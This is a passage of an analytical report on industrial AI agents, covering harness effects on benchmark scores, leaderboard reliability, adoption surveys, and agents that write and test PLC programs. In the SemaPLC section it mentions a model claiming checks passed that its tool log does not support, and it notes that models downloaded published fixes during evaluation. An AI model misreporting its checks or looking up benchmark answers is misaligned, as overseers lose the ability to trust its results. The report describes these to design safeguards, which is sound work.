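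That supports the explanation, but it also shows that a harness can only be judged competent for a particular model and kind of work. OpenCode was the best of the seven harnesses for Qwen3.8-27B in *Harness-Bench*, but in Liu and Han's larger set of software tasks it was the worst of three for the same model, by 8 to 9 points. A small difference between the harnesses probably caused this. When a reply reached the length limit, Claude Code asked the model to continue and OpenCode did not. In OpenCode, 34 attempts ended at the limit, and 33 of them failed. Raising the limit increased successes on the affected tasks from 86 to 99 out of 146, though this could be due to chance.

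How a harness is connected to a benchmark can affect the score more than the choice of harness. *Doc2Harness* (2026) cites Claw-SWE-Bench, a benchmark in which the choice of harness shifted scores by 27.4 points and the choice of model by 29.4. Liu and Han point out that one harness in that study scored 19.1% with a minimal adapter to the benchmark and 73.4% with the full one. Similarly, a buyer who tests an agent through a hastily written connector to the plant historian could reject a good product because of the connector.

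Removing a tool doesn't always hurt performance. In Claude Code, Claude Opus 5 normally solved 35 or 36 of the 45 hardest tasks. It stayed within one task of that when either the file-editing tools or the shell was removed, presumably because the remaining tools could do the same job. An agent in a plant may have no substitute for a missing tool. For example, an agent that writes PLC programs can't find out whether they compile if it has no compiler.

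Tight budgets may also widen the gaps. Zhang, Xu and colleagues allowed 50 steps, which their minimal harness often used up. Dan and colleagues set a 50-minute limit but no step limit. With one model, Liu and Han found that mini-SWE-agent took 141 steps on the hardest tasks and Claude Code took 104. A 50-step limit would have penalised both, and the effect would have been greatest for a harness that wastes steps. When Liu and Han gave OpenCode as much time as Claude Code on the hardest tasks, its timeouts disappeared but its number of successes changed by only one. The other change tested, the longer reply limit described above, may have helped more. Neither test varied the number of steps allowed, so the effect of a step limit remains a conjecture.

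### Whether stronger models need less support

If models can increasingly plan and recover from errors on their own, harness effects should shrink as models improve. In *Harness-Bench*, models with higher average scores varied less across harnesses (rank correlation −0.76). The best average was about 71, so a ceiling on scores doesn't explain the smaller variation.

The pattern is weaker for fully completed tasks. The benchmark awards partial credit, but a separate measure counts only tasks that meet every requirement. GPT-5.6 Sol, the strongest model, had similar average scores in all seven harnesses, but its rate of fully completed tasks varied by 9.1 points. For GLM-5.3, that rate varied by 13.5 points. The second measure is often the relevant one in industry, because a work order with the right diagnosis but the wrong pump number is of little use.

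Starace (2026), in *Scaffold Effects on GAIA*, tested the prediction directly, having registered it in advance. Five models answered GAIA questions, which often require web searches and files, in three harnesses: a plain ReAct loop, a team of planner, actor and rater, and a planner followed by an executor. The table gives the gap between the best and worst harness for the three Claude models, from weakest to strongest, leaving out runs affected by a software fault:

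| Model | Easier questions | Harder questions |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 25 points | 26 points |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 13 points | 22 points |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 3 points | 28 points |

The prediction held only for the easier questions. On the harder ones, Opus scored 84% with the team and 56% with the plain loop. Counting the faulty runs as failures narrows the gap from 28 points to 14.

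The plain loop also had a web browser instead of the search tool and lacked a text editor, so the 28 points can't be credited to planning or teamwork alone. The team and the planner–executor had identical tools and helped Opus by similar amounts relative to the plain loop, as one would expect if the tools were responsible. On the easier questions, however, Haiku got only 22.6% right as planner and executor, significantly worse than in the team. Tools can't explain that difference, so a rigid structure can evidently hurt a weak model.

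Judging by these results, stronger models probably need less help with tasks that are already easy for them, but they may be able to make more use of a good harness on difficult tasks.

### When the harness does all the work

A harness can also account for an agent's performance by making the decisions itself. *The Double Measurement Confound in Agent Benchmarks* (Zhang, Motaali and colleagues, 2026) re-examined a test in which an agent had to download trade records from an unreliable server, remove duplicates and submit the rest. The harness handled every retry, page and duplicate. Kimi and Claude both scored 97.5, and a script with no language model scored 96.8. The scoring was also faulty, because an invented set of records scored as high as the correct one.

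The researchers then gave those decisions to the model and compared the submitted records with the true ones. Scores for eight models now ranged from zero to 0.974. Neither change was enough alone; when the harness made the decisions, even correct scoring could not distinguish between the models.

The original test was useless for choosing a model, but its design would have been fine for getting the records, except that paying for a language model was unnecessary. The same may be true of a nightly pump check that follows a fixed routine.

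### What a leaderboard can rank

Hardy, Azam and colleagues (2026), in *Agent Evaluation Reliability*, asked which rankings would hold if the tasks or harness changed. They used nearly 30,000 task results from HAL's nine benchmarks and a second, smaller collection. Reliability runs from 0, for a ranking that is all noise, to 1. It ranged from 0.935 to 0.994 for rankings of complete agents and, depending on the benchmark, from 0.148 to 0.841 for rankings of the models alone.

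More tasks would hardly help. Some models do unusually well in a particular harness, and testing the same pairs on further tasks only measures that advantage more precisely. With unlimited tasks, the reliability of a model ranking approaches

*M* / (*M* + *I*/*h*)

where *M* is the variance due to lasting differences between models, *I* is the variance due to particular pairings of model and harness, and *h* is the number of harnesses. If *M* and *I* are equal, one harness gives at most 0.5 however many tasks it runs, while four harnesses give up to 0.8. In the HAL data, unlimited tasks would add no more than about 0.10. Most of those benchmarks used only two or three harnesses, so the estimates are themselves uncertain, and for one web-browsing benchmark they allow almost any degree of agreement between harnesses up to about 0.58.

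This study therefore gives a plant some reason to rely on leaderboards when buying a finished agent, because they rank complete agents well, at least on tasks like those in the benchmark. The evidence is much weaker for a plant that wants to put a highly ranked model into its own harness.

### What to report

An evaluation should specify the model, including its version and reasoning setting, and the harness, including its version, tools, memory and checks. Zhang, Xu and colleagues propose a standard "harness card" for this, which also covers permissions and the points where a person must approve an action. To separate the model's effect from the harness's, they recommend testing at least two models in each of two harnesses on the same tasks.

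The budget needs the same detail: steps, time, tokens and maximum reply length. *MedicalHarness* (2026) fixes the deadline and context window for all harnesses but treats output limits and retry rules as part of each harness. This is sensible for a buyer, who will receive the product with those limits in place. Cost should include failed attempts. With GLM-5.3-Flash, Liu and Han detected no difference in success between Claude Code and OpenCode, but a solved task cost 4.28 yuan in Claude Code and 1.36 yuan in OpenCode.

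Evaluators should also say what the agent could look up. In Liu and Han's early runs with web access, the DeepSeek and Qwen models downloaded the published fix in 71% of attempts, and the researchers discarded those runs. An industrial agent tested on old pump failures could similarly find the answer in the technician's closing note in the maintenance system.

Repeated runs help show whether a difference between harnesses is likely to last. With one of their models, Liu and Han found all three harnesses within 0.2 points of one another in a first run of 445 tasks. In the second run, two of them were 3.4 points apart, a difference that was statistically significant in that run alone but not when the runs were combined. Smaller tests are less reliable. With 45 tasks, comparing single runs detects a 13-point difference only about half the time. If one agent correctly diagnoses 34 of 45 old pump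 faults and another diagnoses 30, the plant has no good reason yet to prefer the first.

A single success rate doesn't show how an agent fails. *When Agents Fail* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) separately records whether a run solved the task and whether it ended normally with a result that the evaluator could use. Across more than 52,000 runs, the harness that was best by one measure was not always best by the other. The distinction matters in maintenance because staff can notice a missing work order when an agent crashes before filing it, but a run that ends normally with the wrong diagnosis can send a crew to the wrong pump.

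## Where are these agents used, and how mature are they?

Companies and research institutes are trying agents in factories, refineries, power grids and supply chains, mostly to find information and prepare work for a person to approve. In published accounts, agents that operate equipment themselves are still rare outside laboratories and test plants. Surveys suggest that fewer than one in five manufacturers use agents.

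### What an agent may change

An agent's permissions are a better guide to its risks than the industry where it is used. Four of the five examples below come from *Agentic Industrial AI* (2026), a collection of project reports from the German research institute Fraunhofer IOSB and a partner company.

- Documents and advice: GridCompanion runs power-flow calculations and other analyses for operators in an electricity control room and explains the results, but does not intervene in the grid.
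- Engineering files: FA³ST CreAitor extracts data from machine documentation and turns it into a standardised digital description of the machine, with a user reviewing what it extracts.
- Work orders and schedules: In a project called KARL, an agent reads the production plan and writes shift plans for supervisors.
- Setpoints and other commands: The Teuken4OPC assistant reads the sensors of a test plant with tanks, a pump and a valve, and carries out simple control tasks on request.
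- Physical experiments: ChemCrow, one of the systems that Tang, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Empowering Real-World*, survey, gives a language model chemistry tools, a step toward agents that choose and run their own experiments.

The same assistant can fall into different categories depending on the machine. In Teuken4OPC, the assistant can control the test plant but has read-only access to an injection-moulding machine, where it explains how the machine's parameters affect part quality.

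The list is also not a ranking of danger. A faulty PLC program loaded onto a machine without testing can do more harm than a bad setpoint. A controller can be programmed to reject setpoints outside a safe range, but the faulty program may be the one responsible for enforcing that range.

### Prototypes in the research literature

Henkel and colleagues, who found that agents had shifted from planning production to assisting people, also measured how mature the new systems are. On 8 September 2025 they searched four databases and found 2,341 different publications. A language model scored the titles and abstracts for relevance, and the researchers read the most promising papers in full. They kept 88, each describing an actual application, implementation or case study. All but eight dated from 2024 or 2025.

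Henkel and colleagues then rated each system by technology readiness level (TRL), which runs from 1 (a basic principle) to 9 (a system proven in operation). Three quarters of the systems (66) were at levels 4 to 6, which cover laboratory validation and demonstrations. Another 14 were at levels 1 to 3, and only eight (9.1%) reached levels 7 to 9. Some of those eight may not be in daily use, since level 7 requires only a prototype of the whole system.

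"Industrial" is a broad term here. The largest group, with 34 papers, covers operations and networks, including power grids, cloud computing and telecommunications. Another 28 papers cover engineering and design, 19 cover production and seven cover logistics. Of the 88 systems, 71 were meant to help users and 23 to control something; some had both purposes.

The new agents also have different abilities from the older ones. About 66% of the papers describe interaction with people, up 37 percentage points from the earlier review. The share describing how agents handle incomplete or ambiguous information rose 35 points to 42%. The share describing negotiation between agents fell 39 points, perhaps partly because most of the new systems have few agents.

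Only about a third of the papers give evidence that the system is robust to disturbances, much as in the earlier review. This is probably the most important comparison for a plant, because an agent that converses well can still fail when a sensor drops out. However, the percentages reflect what the papers describe, and some of the abilities they describe have had little testing.

Very little of the published evidence comes from agents in real operation, which makes vendors' claims hard to check. The 9.1% figure is not a reliable estimate of the share of all industrial agents in operation, because companies have little incentive to publish once a system works, and confidentiality agreements may stop them. The review also undercounts early research because it excluded purely conceptual papers. The researchers often had to infer the readiness level from how a paper described its tests.

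### Agents already in production

*Measuring Agents in Production* (Pan, Arabzadeh and colleagues, 2026), first posted in December 2025, draws on evidence from developers, combining 20 case studies with a survey of 306 practitioners. Fourteen of the case studies concern systems in production and six concern pilots. The main survey results cover 86 systems that were in production or being piloted.

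People supervise most of these agents closely. In the survey, 68% run for at most ten steps before a person intervenes, and 74% depend mainly on people to evaluate their output. More than 90% serve people rather than other software. Two thirds may take minutes or longer to respond, which suits background work such as preparing a report but rules out control tasks that need fast responses.

The developers told the researchers that they deliberately gave up some capability to keep the agents reliable. Their choice makes sense because longer tasks are more likely to fail. If each step has a 99% chance of success and errors are independent, a ten-step task succeeds 90.4% of the time and a fifty-step task succeeds 60.5% of the time.

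These results apply only loosely to industry, because the systems come from 26 domains, most commonly technology, finance and corporate services. One of the 20 case studies involves infrastructure maintenance. The team in that case tuned its own model because the volume of work made commercial models too expensive. Pan and colleagues also recruited partly through their professional networks, so they don't treat the percentages as estimates for all agents.

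The data are from April to November 2025, before the 2026 models. Agents can now work for much longer, as *RoboTeam* showed with robot-arm tasks, and a limit of ten steps may already be outdated for writing software. Whether plants would relax the limit is less clear, because a spoiled batch is still as hard to undo when the model is more capable.

### What operators and vendors report

GE Appliances uses more than 800 agents in its factories, warehouses and supply chain, according to PYMNTS's *800 AI Agents Now Run GE Appliances’ Factory Floor*. The headline overstates what they do. Workers use the agents to query production data without waiting for a data scientist. One agent handles communication with more than 600 suppliers, and the company credits it with reducing back orders by 25%.

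NPR's *'It can outthink me'* (2026), reported from one of the company's plants in Georgia, fits this more modest description. Managers there start the day with AI-generated reports on likely problems and possible solutions. If the data show a motor running hot, the plant schedules a repair. The systems that stop the line by themselves are inspection cameras, which respond to defects such as a wrong gasket, but a camera with one fixed response is ordinary automation, even if it uses AI to recognise the defect.

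EnterpriseAM's *ERC is piloting new AI agent to predict equipment failures* (2026) reports that the Egyptian Refining Company is piloting an agent that looks for sensor patterns that preceded past failures. The agent puts together a maintenance case, including old work orders and delivery times for spare parts, and engineers check the case before they schedule an outage. Ahmed Heikal, chairman of Qalaa Holdings, says an unplanned shutdown costs $35 million, because restarting takes seven days at $5 million a day. That cost explains why the refinery wants the agent, but it is not evidence that the agent prevents shutdowns.

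Mining companies report more advanced uses, though not necessarily of agents. According to Canadian Mining Journal's *Mining Forum*, the consultancy McKinsey found that 15 of 19 large miners claimed financial gains from AI in the third quarter of 2026, up from four in the previous quarter. McKinsey did not name the miners or give amounts, and the quarter was not yet over.

McKinsey's ratings of individual uses are more informative. Its top rating requires a tool in production and a financial figure in the company's results or a regulatory filing. Among uses in processing plants, only adjusting mills and flotation cells, which separate minerals with bubbles, earned that rating. The most advanced companies connect the models directly to the plant's controls while operators supervise. But the ratings cover AI of every kind, and a numerical optimiser can adjust a mill without a language model,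 so these tools may not be agents. EnterpriseAM describes a system that recommends setpoints for grinding in cement plants, which may not be an agent either. Its developer calls it an energy management system and doesn't say that it contains an agent.

Many of the vendors' announcements are about future systems. In October 2026, Honeywell announced plans for an AI platform at the Dangote refinery in Nigeria (Chemical Processing, *Honeywell Launches AI Platform at Dangote Refinery*). Honeywell's preliminary estimate is a benefit of more than $60 million a year, assuming the refinery runs at full capacity.

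The same month, Schneider Electric, NVIDIA and Hewlett Packard Enterprise said they were developing agents that could "recommend or initiate corrective actions". Chemical Processing's *Schneider Electric, NVIDIA and HPE Develop Industrial AI Agents* cites CMPC as the example of existing use. CMPC, a paper producer, has run Schneider's monitoring system in Chile for three years. The companies say agents could build on that system, so CMPC's experience is evidence for the monitoring, not the agents.

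Other vendors have added agents to their products. Emerson, which makes automation systems, has added them to its software for chemical processes, according to *Emerson adds AI agents to engineering, production software* (Cassels, 2026). NVIDIA (2026) has published a design for agents that investigate production problems. Neither announcement measures how many plants use the agents.

### How many firms use agents

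Far more manufacturers plan to use agents than use them now. *Agentic AI*, by Henderson, Chavali and Berckman, cites an early 2025 survey by the Manufacturing Leadership Council in which 6% of manufacturers used agentic AI and 24% expected to within two years. TecnoAndroid's *Agenti AI in fabbrica* cites the World Manufacturing Report 2026, which put use below 20% but found that more than 60% of manufacturing executives planned to introduce agents within two years. Use has probably grown, but the amount can't be calculated from two different surveys.

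Expectations are even higher in Snowflake's *製造業がエージェント型AIでオペレーショナルROIを最大化する方法*, where 51% of about 300 manufacturing decision-makers expected to have agents in production within 12 months. Snowflake sells data software that such projects need, and its respondents may be unusually interested in agents.

Surveys suggesting that most manufacturers will soon have agents probably overrepresent large or enthusiastic companies, because official US figures show that few firms use AI of any kind. *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion* (2026), which draws on a nationally representative Census Bureau survey, found that only 18% of firms used AI in a business function between November 2025 and January 2026, or 32% when firms are weighted by number of employees. Manufacturing was in the lower half of sectors for AI use, according to the NC Department of Commerce's *How North Carolina Businesses Are Using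 Artificial Intelligence*.

AI use varies greatly with firm size. In *The U.S. Census Bureau and “Super Intelligence”*, Willison (2026) calculated from the Bureau's data that 40.7% of US firms with at least 250 employees were using AI by October 2026. Manufacturing may also be catching up. It had the fastest yearly growth in workers' use of generative AI among the five large sectors compared in the Federal Reserve's *Monitoring AI Adoption in the US Economy* (2026).

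Most companies with agents have not scaled them up. News Anyway's *Most Businesses Struggle with Agentic AI Adoption, Deloitte Survey Finds* (2026) describes a survey of 501 US business leaders in five industries, including finance and life sciences. It found 42% testing a few agents, 43% expanding their use and 15% running coordinated agents at scale. These shares add up to 100%, so the survey seems to have covered only companies that already had agents. If so, the share of all companies running coordinated agents at scale must be lower than 15%.

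### What holds firms back

The most detailed account of the barriers comes from software development. *Agentic AI in Industry* (Alvanakis Apostolou, Bosch and Holmström Olsson, 2026) draws on interviews with 16 practitioners at 12 companies. It rates each company by its most advanced use in production, on a scale from 0 (employees use AI tools on their own initiative) to 5 (agents monitor, repair and rewrite software without help).

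Seven companies were at level 1, with assistants that explain or help write code. Four were at level 2, where agents do limited tasks such as reviewing code or analysing logs. One had reached level 3, where several agents divide up work under human direction. Typical companies are probably less advanced, because the researchers recruited people already familiar with AI.

Four barriers kept coming up:

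- The information an agent needs is scattered across code, requirements and regulations, and there is often too much of it for the model's context.
- Models do worse with a company's own programming languages, hardware tools and internal terms, which are rare in their training data.
- The same request can produce different results, and passing tests does not prove that a program does what its designers intended.
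- Confidentiality rules can keep data on the company's premises, where the available models are often smaller and less capable.

The barriers make one another worse. One company improved its agent's search across documents, but the cloud version could access only documents stored in the cloud. Another ran models locally to protect its code, then had to adapt them to its proprietary languages at considerable cost.

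Four of the 12 companies had experimental agents that could do more than the companies trusted them to do in production. One of the four, in a safety-regulated field, built a team of agents to assess the risks of malfunctions. It could not use them for safety-related work because that required documented limits on the tool's behaviour, which nobody could provide for a system whose output varies. Agents did better where people could check their output. At another company, agents that reviewed code reportedly cut the time to resolve a bug from days or weeks to hours.

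All of this concerns software, where compilers and tests catch many errors with little effort. Fewer such checks exist for diagnosing a pump or changing a setpoint, so verification is likely to be harder in a plant.

Broader surveys also identify data and trust as obstacles. In the Deloitte survey, 72% of leaders cited the lack of a unified, accessible data foundation, 70% an inability to trust and govern agents, and 67% the cost and complexity of integration. News Anyway gives no separate figures for manufacturers. In a separate survey, 43% of manufacturers told Snowflake that fragmented data was the biggest obstacle to expanding AI. Snowflake has a commercial interest in that answer, but the interviews with software developers support it.

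In a Deloitte survey of manufacturers about AI in general, 79% saw a risk of disrupted operations, 51% saw a risk to cybersecurity or data protection, and only 15% named the reliability of the system or model. The last figure is a little surprising, since an unreliable model can disrupt operations. Perhaps respondents worry more about connecting AI to a running plant than about the model itself.

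Some data problems begin before any software is involved. Ravikanth Malladi, an adviser to the mining company Freeport-McMoRan, told the conference covered by Canadian Mining Journal that AI can do little for maintenance if an oil sample never reaches the laboratory and its result never enters the company's records.

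## Can agents write and test the software that runs machines?

Agents can write programs for machine controllers, but getting a program to compile is easier than getting it to work correctly. In one test on 65 sections of industrial plants, programs from the best harness compiled 89% of the time, but only about half of their outputs matched those of a correct program.

### Why a short program is hard to deliver

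A PLC reruns its whole program in every cycle, or scan, perhaps every 100 to 1,000 milliseconds (Koziolek, Braun and colleagues, *Spec2Control*, 2025). Some values have to carry over from one scan to the next and others don't. Confusing the two causes faults that may not appear for a long time.

In an invented example, a valve should open five seconds after a pump starts. The program uses a standard timer but calls it only while the start command is on. On the first start, the valve opens on time. When the operator stops the pump, the program no longer calls the timer, so the timer never registers the stop and never resets. On the second start, the valve opens immediately. The program compiles and passes any test that starts the pump only once.

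The program also has to fit an existing project, with its own signal names and function blocks (reusable components with fixed inputs and outputs, such as a valve controller). Someone must configure the hardware and assign each sensor to an input, usually in the PLC vendor's software. *Agentic AI Architecture Concepts for the Engineering of Automation Systems* (2026) cites this mix of tasks, along with strict correctness requirements, as the reason language models have been harder to use here than in ordinary programming.

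Contractors often write the requirements as prose, in documents called control narratives that run from five to more than 500 pages and can be vague or contradictory. A narrative might say that acid may flow into a reactor only while the level is between 20% and 90%. A control engineer turns that into a block for the level sensor, a block for the flow controller and the connections between them. According to Koziolek and colleagues, who work at the automation company ABB, the work for a mid-sized plant can take ten engineers more than a year.

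In early tests, many programs compiled but did not do their job. In *Agents4PLC*, Liu, Zeng and colleagues (2024) built a team of agents that retrieve documents, plan, write code, debug and validate. With GPT-4o, all 23 test programs compiled, but only 8 of the 16 easy ones and 2 of the 7 harder ones met the requirements. ChatDev, a general-purpose team of coding agents, sometimes wrote Python or C++ instead of PLC code.

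### How SemaPLC checks a program

Tu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *SemaPLC*, describe a harness developed at the appliance maker Midea and the robot maker KUKA. It works in a loop:

1. The harness finds the signal names, function blocks and build rules that the requested piece of logic will need.
2. The model writes that piece and leaves the rest of the project alone.
3. The agent reviews the code against the requirement, using a checklist from the developers. The checklist asks, for example, whether the program sets every output, whether a limit means "above" or "at or above", and what the equipment does during a fault.
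4. A compiler builds the code together with the rest of the project.
5. The agent runs a test copy, forces the inputs to chosen values and compares the outputs with what the requirement demands.
6. If a check fails, the model repairs the code with the help of the error report. Each check allows at most two repairs.
7. Any edit voids every earlier result, and the checks start again.

Even a one-line change voids everything, because a different initial value can affect several checks. The alternative is to trust the model's guess about which ones. The limit on repairs carries over from one version to the next, so the model can't get more attempts by rewriting the program.

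The harness determines when the work is finished. If the model reports that a check passed but the log of tool calls doesn't support this, the harness counts the check as not done. Before delivery, it also confirms that the file is identical to the last version that compiled and contains no leftover test addresses. When the repair attempts or the budget run out, the harness gives an engineer a list of unresolved checks instead of a finished program.

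Step 5 is the weak point because the same model writes the code and works out the expected outputs from the same text. If it misreads the requirement, the code can be wrong and still pass the test. Tu and colleagues acknowledge this and scored the finished programs against separate references that the agent never saw.

### A wrong setpoint in a refinery

In one task, set in a coking refinery, the program should send a control block a setpoint of 500 if flow is low and 2,500 if the flow transmitter fails. If both happen, it should send 2,500.

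Two older systems, LLM4PLC and AutoPLC, produced programs that didn't compile. The program from Agents4PLC compiled, but it set the value for a fault before the value for low flow. When both conditions held, the low-flow value overwrote the fault value within the same scan. SemaPLC's first draft also compiled, but it used one fixed value for both causes.

| Condition | Required | Agents4PLC | SemaPLC's first draft |
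|---|---|---|---|
| Low flow only | 500 | 500 | 2,500 |
| Transmitter fault only | 2,500 | 2,500 | 2,500 |
| Both | 2,500 | 500 | 2,500 |

Only the 2,500 under low flow comes from a test run. The other outputs in the table follow from the descriptions of the code. When the agent forced low flow and saw 2,500 instead of 500, it left the control block alone and changed how the program chose the value. It then recompiled the program and reran the tests, which confirmed the values for low flow and for a fault.

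The table also shows why the choice of tests matters. Both incorrect programs would have passed a test of the fault alone. Testing low flow and the fault separately would have caught SemaPLC's mistake but not the one in the Agents4PLC program, which appears only when both conditions occur together.

### What the checks achieve

Tu and colleagues tested seven language models on two sets of tasks. The first set has 117 self-contained program units from a later version of the Agents4PLC benchmark. PLC engineers found wrong constants, contradictions and other defects in the benchmark, so the team revised 53 of the 117 tasks before using them.

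A formal verifier checked these programs. It tries to prove that a property, such as "the motor never runs while the stop button is pressed", holds for every possible input. A program passed if the verifier proved at least 80% of its properties, so a program with five properties could violate one of them and still pass.

Without SemaPLC's tools and written guidance on PLC programming, the models passed 55.3% of tasks on average. With the full harness they passed 72.6%, compared with 63.9% for Agents4PLC. DeepSeek-V4-Flash gained the most, rising from 34.2% to 67.5%, while GPT-5.5 rose from 71.8% to 82.1%. The experiment removed the tools and the guidance together, so it can't show which of them helped more.

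The second set is closer to real work. Each of its 65 tasks asks for one section of a plant inside an existing project. The researchers ran each program and a hidden reference program under up to six scenarios, such as normal operation and a sensor reading beyond its limit, and compared the outputs. They also checked the program's text for expected elements, such as required function calls and constants. These are averages over the seven models:

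| Harness | Programs that compiled | Text checks passed | Agreement with reference outputs |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLM4PLC | 58.7% | 75.7% | 22.4% |
| AutoPLC | 81.5% | 74.0% | 31.4% |
| Agents4PLC | 71.2% | 71.7% | 30.3% |
| SemaPLC | 89.4% | 81.6% | 52.2% |

Among the three older systems, LLM4PLC did best on the text checks and worst when the programs ran. An engineer who skims a program for the right blocks and numbers could easily approve one that doesn't work.

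The 52.2% is an average over outputs, not the share of programs that work. An output counts as correct only if every sampled value equals the reference, so a harmless delay of one sample would count as a failure. But the score ignores alarm and fault outputs, so a program with a broken alarm could get a perfect score.

SemaPLC's lead also depends on the model. With MiniMax-M2.7, the weakest of the seven models on these tasks, SemaPLC scored 31.3% and the best older system scored 4.5%. With GPT-5.5, the scores were 65.4% and 63.6%. Tu and colleagues didn't repeat their runs, so the 1.8-point gap could easily be chance. With a strong model, this harness may therefore do little to improve the first version, but the plant would still get the record of which checks the delivered file passed.

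### What each check costs

With DeepSeek-V4-Flash, the researchers added the checks one at a time on the 65 plant tasks:

| Checks in use | Programs that compiled | Agreement with reference outputs | Tokens per task |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 64.6% | 23.1% | 34,000 |
| Review against the requirement | 70.8% | 30.3% | 60,000 |
| Review and compiler | 83.1% | 43.7% | 74,000 |
| Review, compiler and test runs | 84.6% | 54.1% | 129,000 |

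The compiler gave the largest gain per token, raising agreement by 13.4 points for 14,000 tokens, or about 1,000 tokens a point. Reviewing the requirement used about 3,600 tokens a point and test runs about 5,300. Running the checks in a different order might change these figures, since each check can catch only the errors that the earlier ones missed. Test runs raised agreement by 10.4 points but raised the share of programs that compiled by only 1.5, so most of their benefit probably came from fixing behaviour or missing outputs in programs that already compiled.

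As the researchers added checks, wrong values rose from 2.1% of all outcomes to 24.4%. Without checks, most outcomes were programs that didn't run or outputs that didn't exist, so few values could be wrong. Counting only the outputs that the tests could observe, 92% were correct without checks and 69% with all of them, probably because the checks got harder programs to run, and these still contained mistakes. Even with every check in place, 18.2% of outcomes were missing outputs, which point to faulty connections with the rest of the project.

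The loop makes many more model calls than its rivals, but its cost rises much less. On the plant tasks, SemaPLC made 34.1 requests per task and Agents4PLC made 6.9, but SemaPLC's tokens cost only 49% more, partly because of caching. Typical times were almost equal, at just under six minutes. On the self-contained units, SemaPLC took 71 seconds, while Agents4PLC took 454 because it runs the slow formal verifier inside its loop.

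### Why timers defeat the verifier

Formal verification would be the strongest evidence for a control program, because tests cover only the situations somebody thought to try. In a separate analysis of 1,293 programs from SemaPLC, the verifier reached a verdict on 75.7% of properties for programs with neither timers nor decimal numbers, and on 87.0% for programs with decimals. For the 32 programs with timers, it reached no verdict on any of the 174 properties. In most cases the verifier didn't support the construct or failed to translate the program.

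The main experiment counted an undecided property as unproved, so a program like these 32 would fail even if it were correct. The 72.6% pass rate therefore partly reflects the verifier's limits. Those limits also matter to industrial users, because delays and timeouts are very common in machine control. The valve that opens too early on the second start has this kind of timing fault.

Test runs can find such faults only if they include a second start and last long enough. They can also miss a brief wrong output between two samples. SemaPLC has a tool that records every scan, which would help, but the benchmark relied on sampled outputs.

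### One agent with the right tool

Agents4PLC divides the work among several agents, while SemaPLC uses one agent with many tools. Their scores can't show which arrangement is better, because the systems also differ in their checks and instructions.

*Benchmarking Agentic AI Architectures for Automation Engineering* (Bühlmann, Madsen and colleagues, 2026) reports a more direct comparison, made at the Karlsruhe Institute of Technology. It covers seven arrangements, from an engineer prompting a language model by hand to teams of agents that retrieve documents and exchange messages. The agents had to handle hardware configuration as well as code, and the researchers judged the results with predefined hardware tests.

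A single agent that worked in a feedback loop and had access to the vendor's engineering tool did best. Access to the tool was particularly important. Adding more agents or document retrieval barely helped, and Bühlmann and colleagues attribute this to the tasks being too simple to justify the extra work of coordination.

That explanation is plausible but untested, since the study has only two use cases. A production line with twenty stations might benefit from a team, as the robot-arm tasks in *RoboTeam* did. Liu and colleagues provide some support for the result on document retrieval. Their system solved 8 of the 16 easy tasks with retrieval and 11 without it, and 2 of the 7 harder tasks with retrieval and 1 without it. With so few tasks, we can conclude only that retrieval doesn't reliably help.

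A company starting out would therefore do better to connect one agent to its engineering software than to design a team of agents. Vendors are making this easier. According to Beckhoff's *Open, model-independent AI assistance for automation programming and controls engineering*, the company's agent connects to its PLC, hardware and documentation tools through MCP. Automation World's *Siemens Expands Automation Portfolio Toward AI-Powered, Autonomous Production* reports that Siemens has extended a file format that AI systems can process to cover hardware configuration.

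### Why Spec2Control scores 98.6%

ABB's Spec2Control turns control narratives into function block diagrams, in which engineers connect ready-made blocks on a screen. It got 98.6% of the important connections right. Although SemaPLC's 65 plant tasks come from Spec2Control's test set, the two systems' scores measure very different things, so Spec2Control may not be as far ahead as it seems.

Spec2Control is mostly a fixed workflow rather than an agent that chooses its own steps. It splits the narrative into sections and, for each one, selects the relevant blocks and one of about a dozen common control strategies. The model then creates the blocks, connects them, and adds parameters, alarms and interlocks in separate steps. An interlock ties one device to another, for example by stopping a pump when a tank is full. Ordinary software draws the diagram.

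With GPT-5, the workflow chose the right strategy in all 65 sections and set 168 of 173 alarm parameters correctly. The 98.6% figure covers only the connections that belong to the chosen control strategy. Koziolek and colleagues left out the "glue logic", the Boolean expressions, timers and arithmetic between the blocks, because there are many valid ways to write it. They compared the diagrams with an expert-reviewed baseline but did not run them against simulated equipment.

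A program can therefore have every strategy connection right and still send 2,500 instead of 500, because the score omits the logic that chooses between the two values. But SemaPLC's test penalises any mistake that reaches a scored output. SemaPLC also writes text in a different PLC language, so the tasks differ slightly.

Koziolek and colleagues reasonably argue that a model that can only connect tested blocks has fewer ways to go wrong than one that writes everything from scratch, and that plants already simulate and test control logic before they use it. But those tests have to catch the errors in the logic that connects the blocks, and engineers should allow time for that.

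Both sets of results are based on ten narratives that Koziolek and colleagues had a language model write from textbook descriptions and plant diagrams, because customers' narratives are confidential. Control engineers judged them realistic, but the researchers admit that they may lack the gaps and contradictions of real documents. ABB also tried the workflow on several commercial projects, including a desalination plant. It reports similar quality for self-contained sections without step-by-step sequences, but gives no scores for these trials.

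### From code to a moving machine

*From Code Generator to Engineering Companion* (Kersting and Benndorf, 2026) describes an agent, developed at the research institute Fraunhofer IOSB-INA, that programs the Mitsubishi PLC of a physical machine for sorting chrome, red and black metal discs. The agent has four levels of access: giving advice, writing code, compiling it and loading it onto the PLC. An engineer has to trigger the compilation and confirm the final step.

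The agent works from the plant's list of inputs and outputs, its signal names, its hardware configuration and its existing programs. When asked in the demonstration whether blue discs were available, the agent replied that the plant had no magazine, sensor or sorting path for them. It then wrote a program for a requested sequence of discs, and the machine ran it.

The signal lists were not enough, so the engineers also had to explain where the magazines stood, what a sensor's signal meant and which way the belt moved. A person standing beside the machine sees these things at once, so nobody may have written them down. An agent for an older plant would probably also need someone to describe them.

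Kersting and Benndorf have demonstrated the system on one machine and plan a quantitative evaluation. In the conversation they present, the engineer loads the program as soon as it compiles, skipping the stage at which SemaPLC found the wrong setpoint. This risk is reasonable for a demonstration machine that sorts discs but would not be for a refinery.

### How companies arrive at their time savings

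Siemens launched the Eigen Engineering Agent in April 2026. It works inside TIA Portal, the company's engineering software, which has more than 600,000 users. The agent writes and tests PLC code, builds operator screens, and configures drives, hardware and networks. Siemens' *The new AI agent doesn't just make suggestions* (2026) adds that the agent can now read electrical design files and generate a structured project from a plain description of a machine.

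Siemens, KUKA and ABB all report large savings, but they obtained their figures in very different ways:

| Reported benefit | How the company obtained it | Main gap |
|---|---|---|
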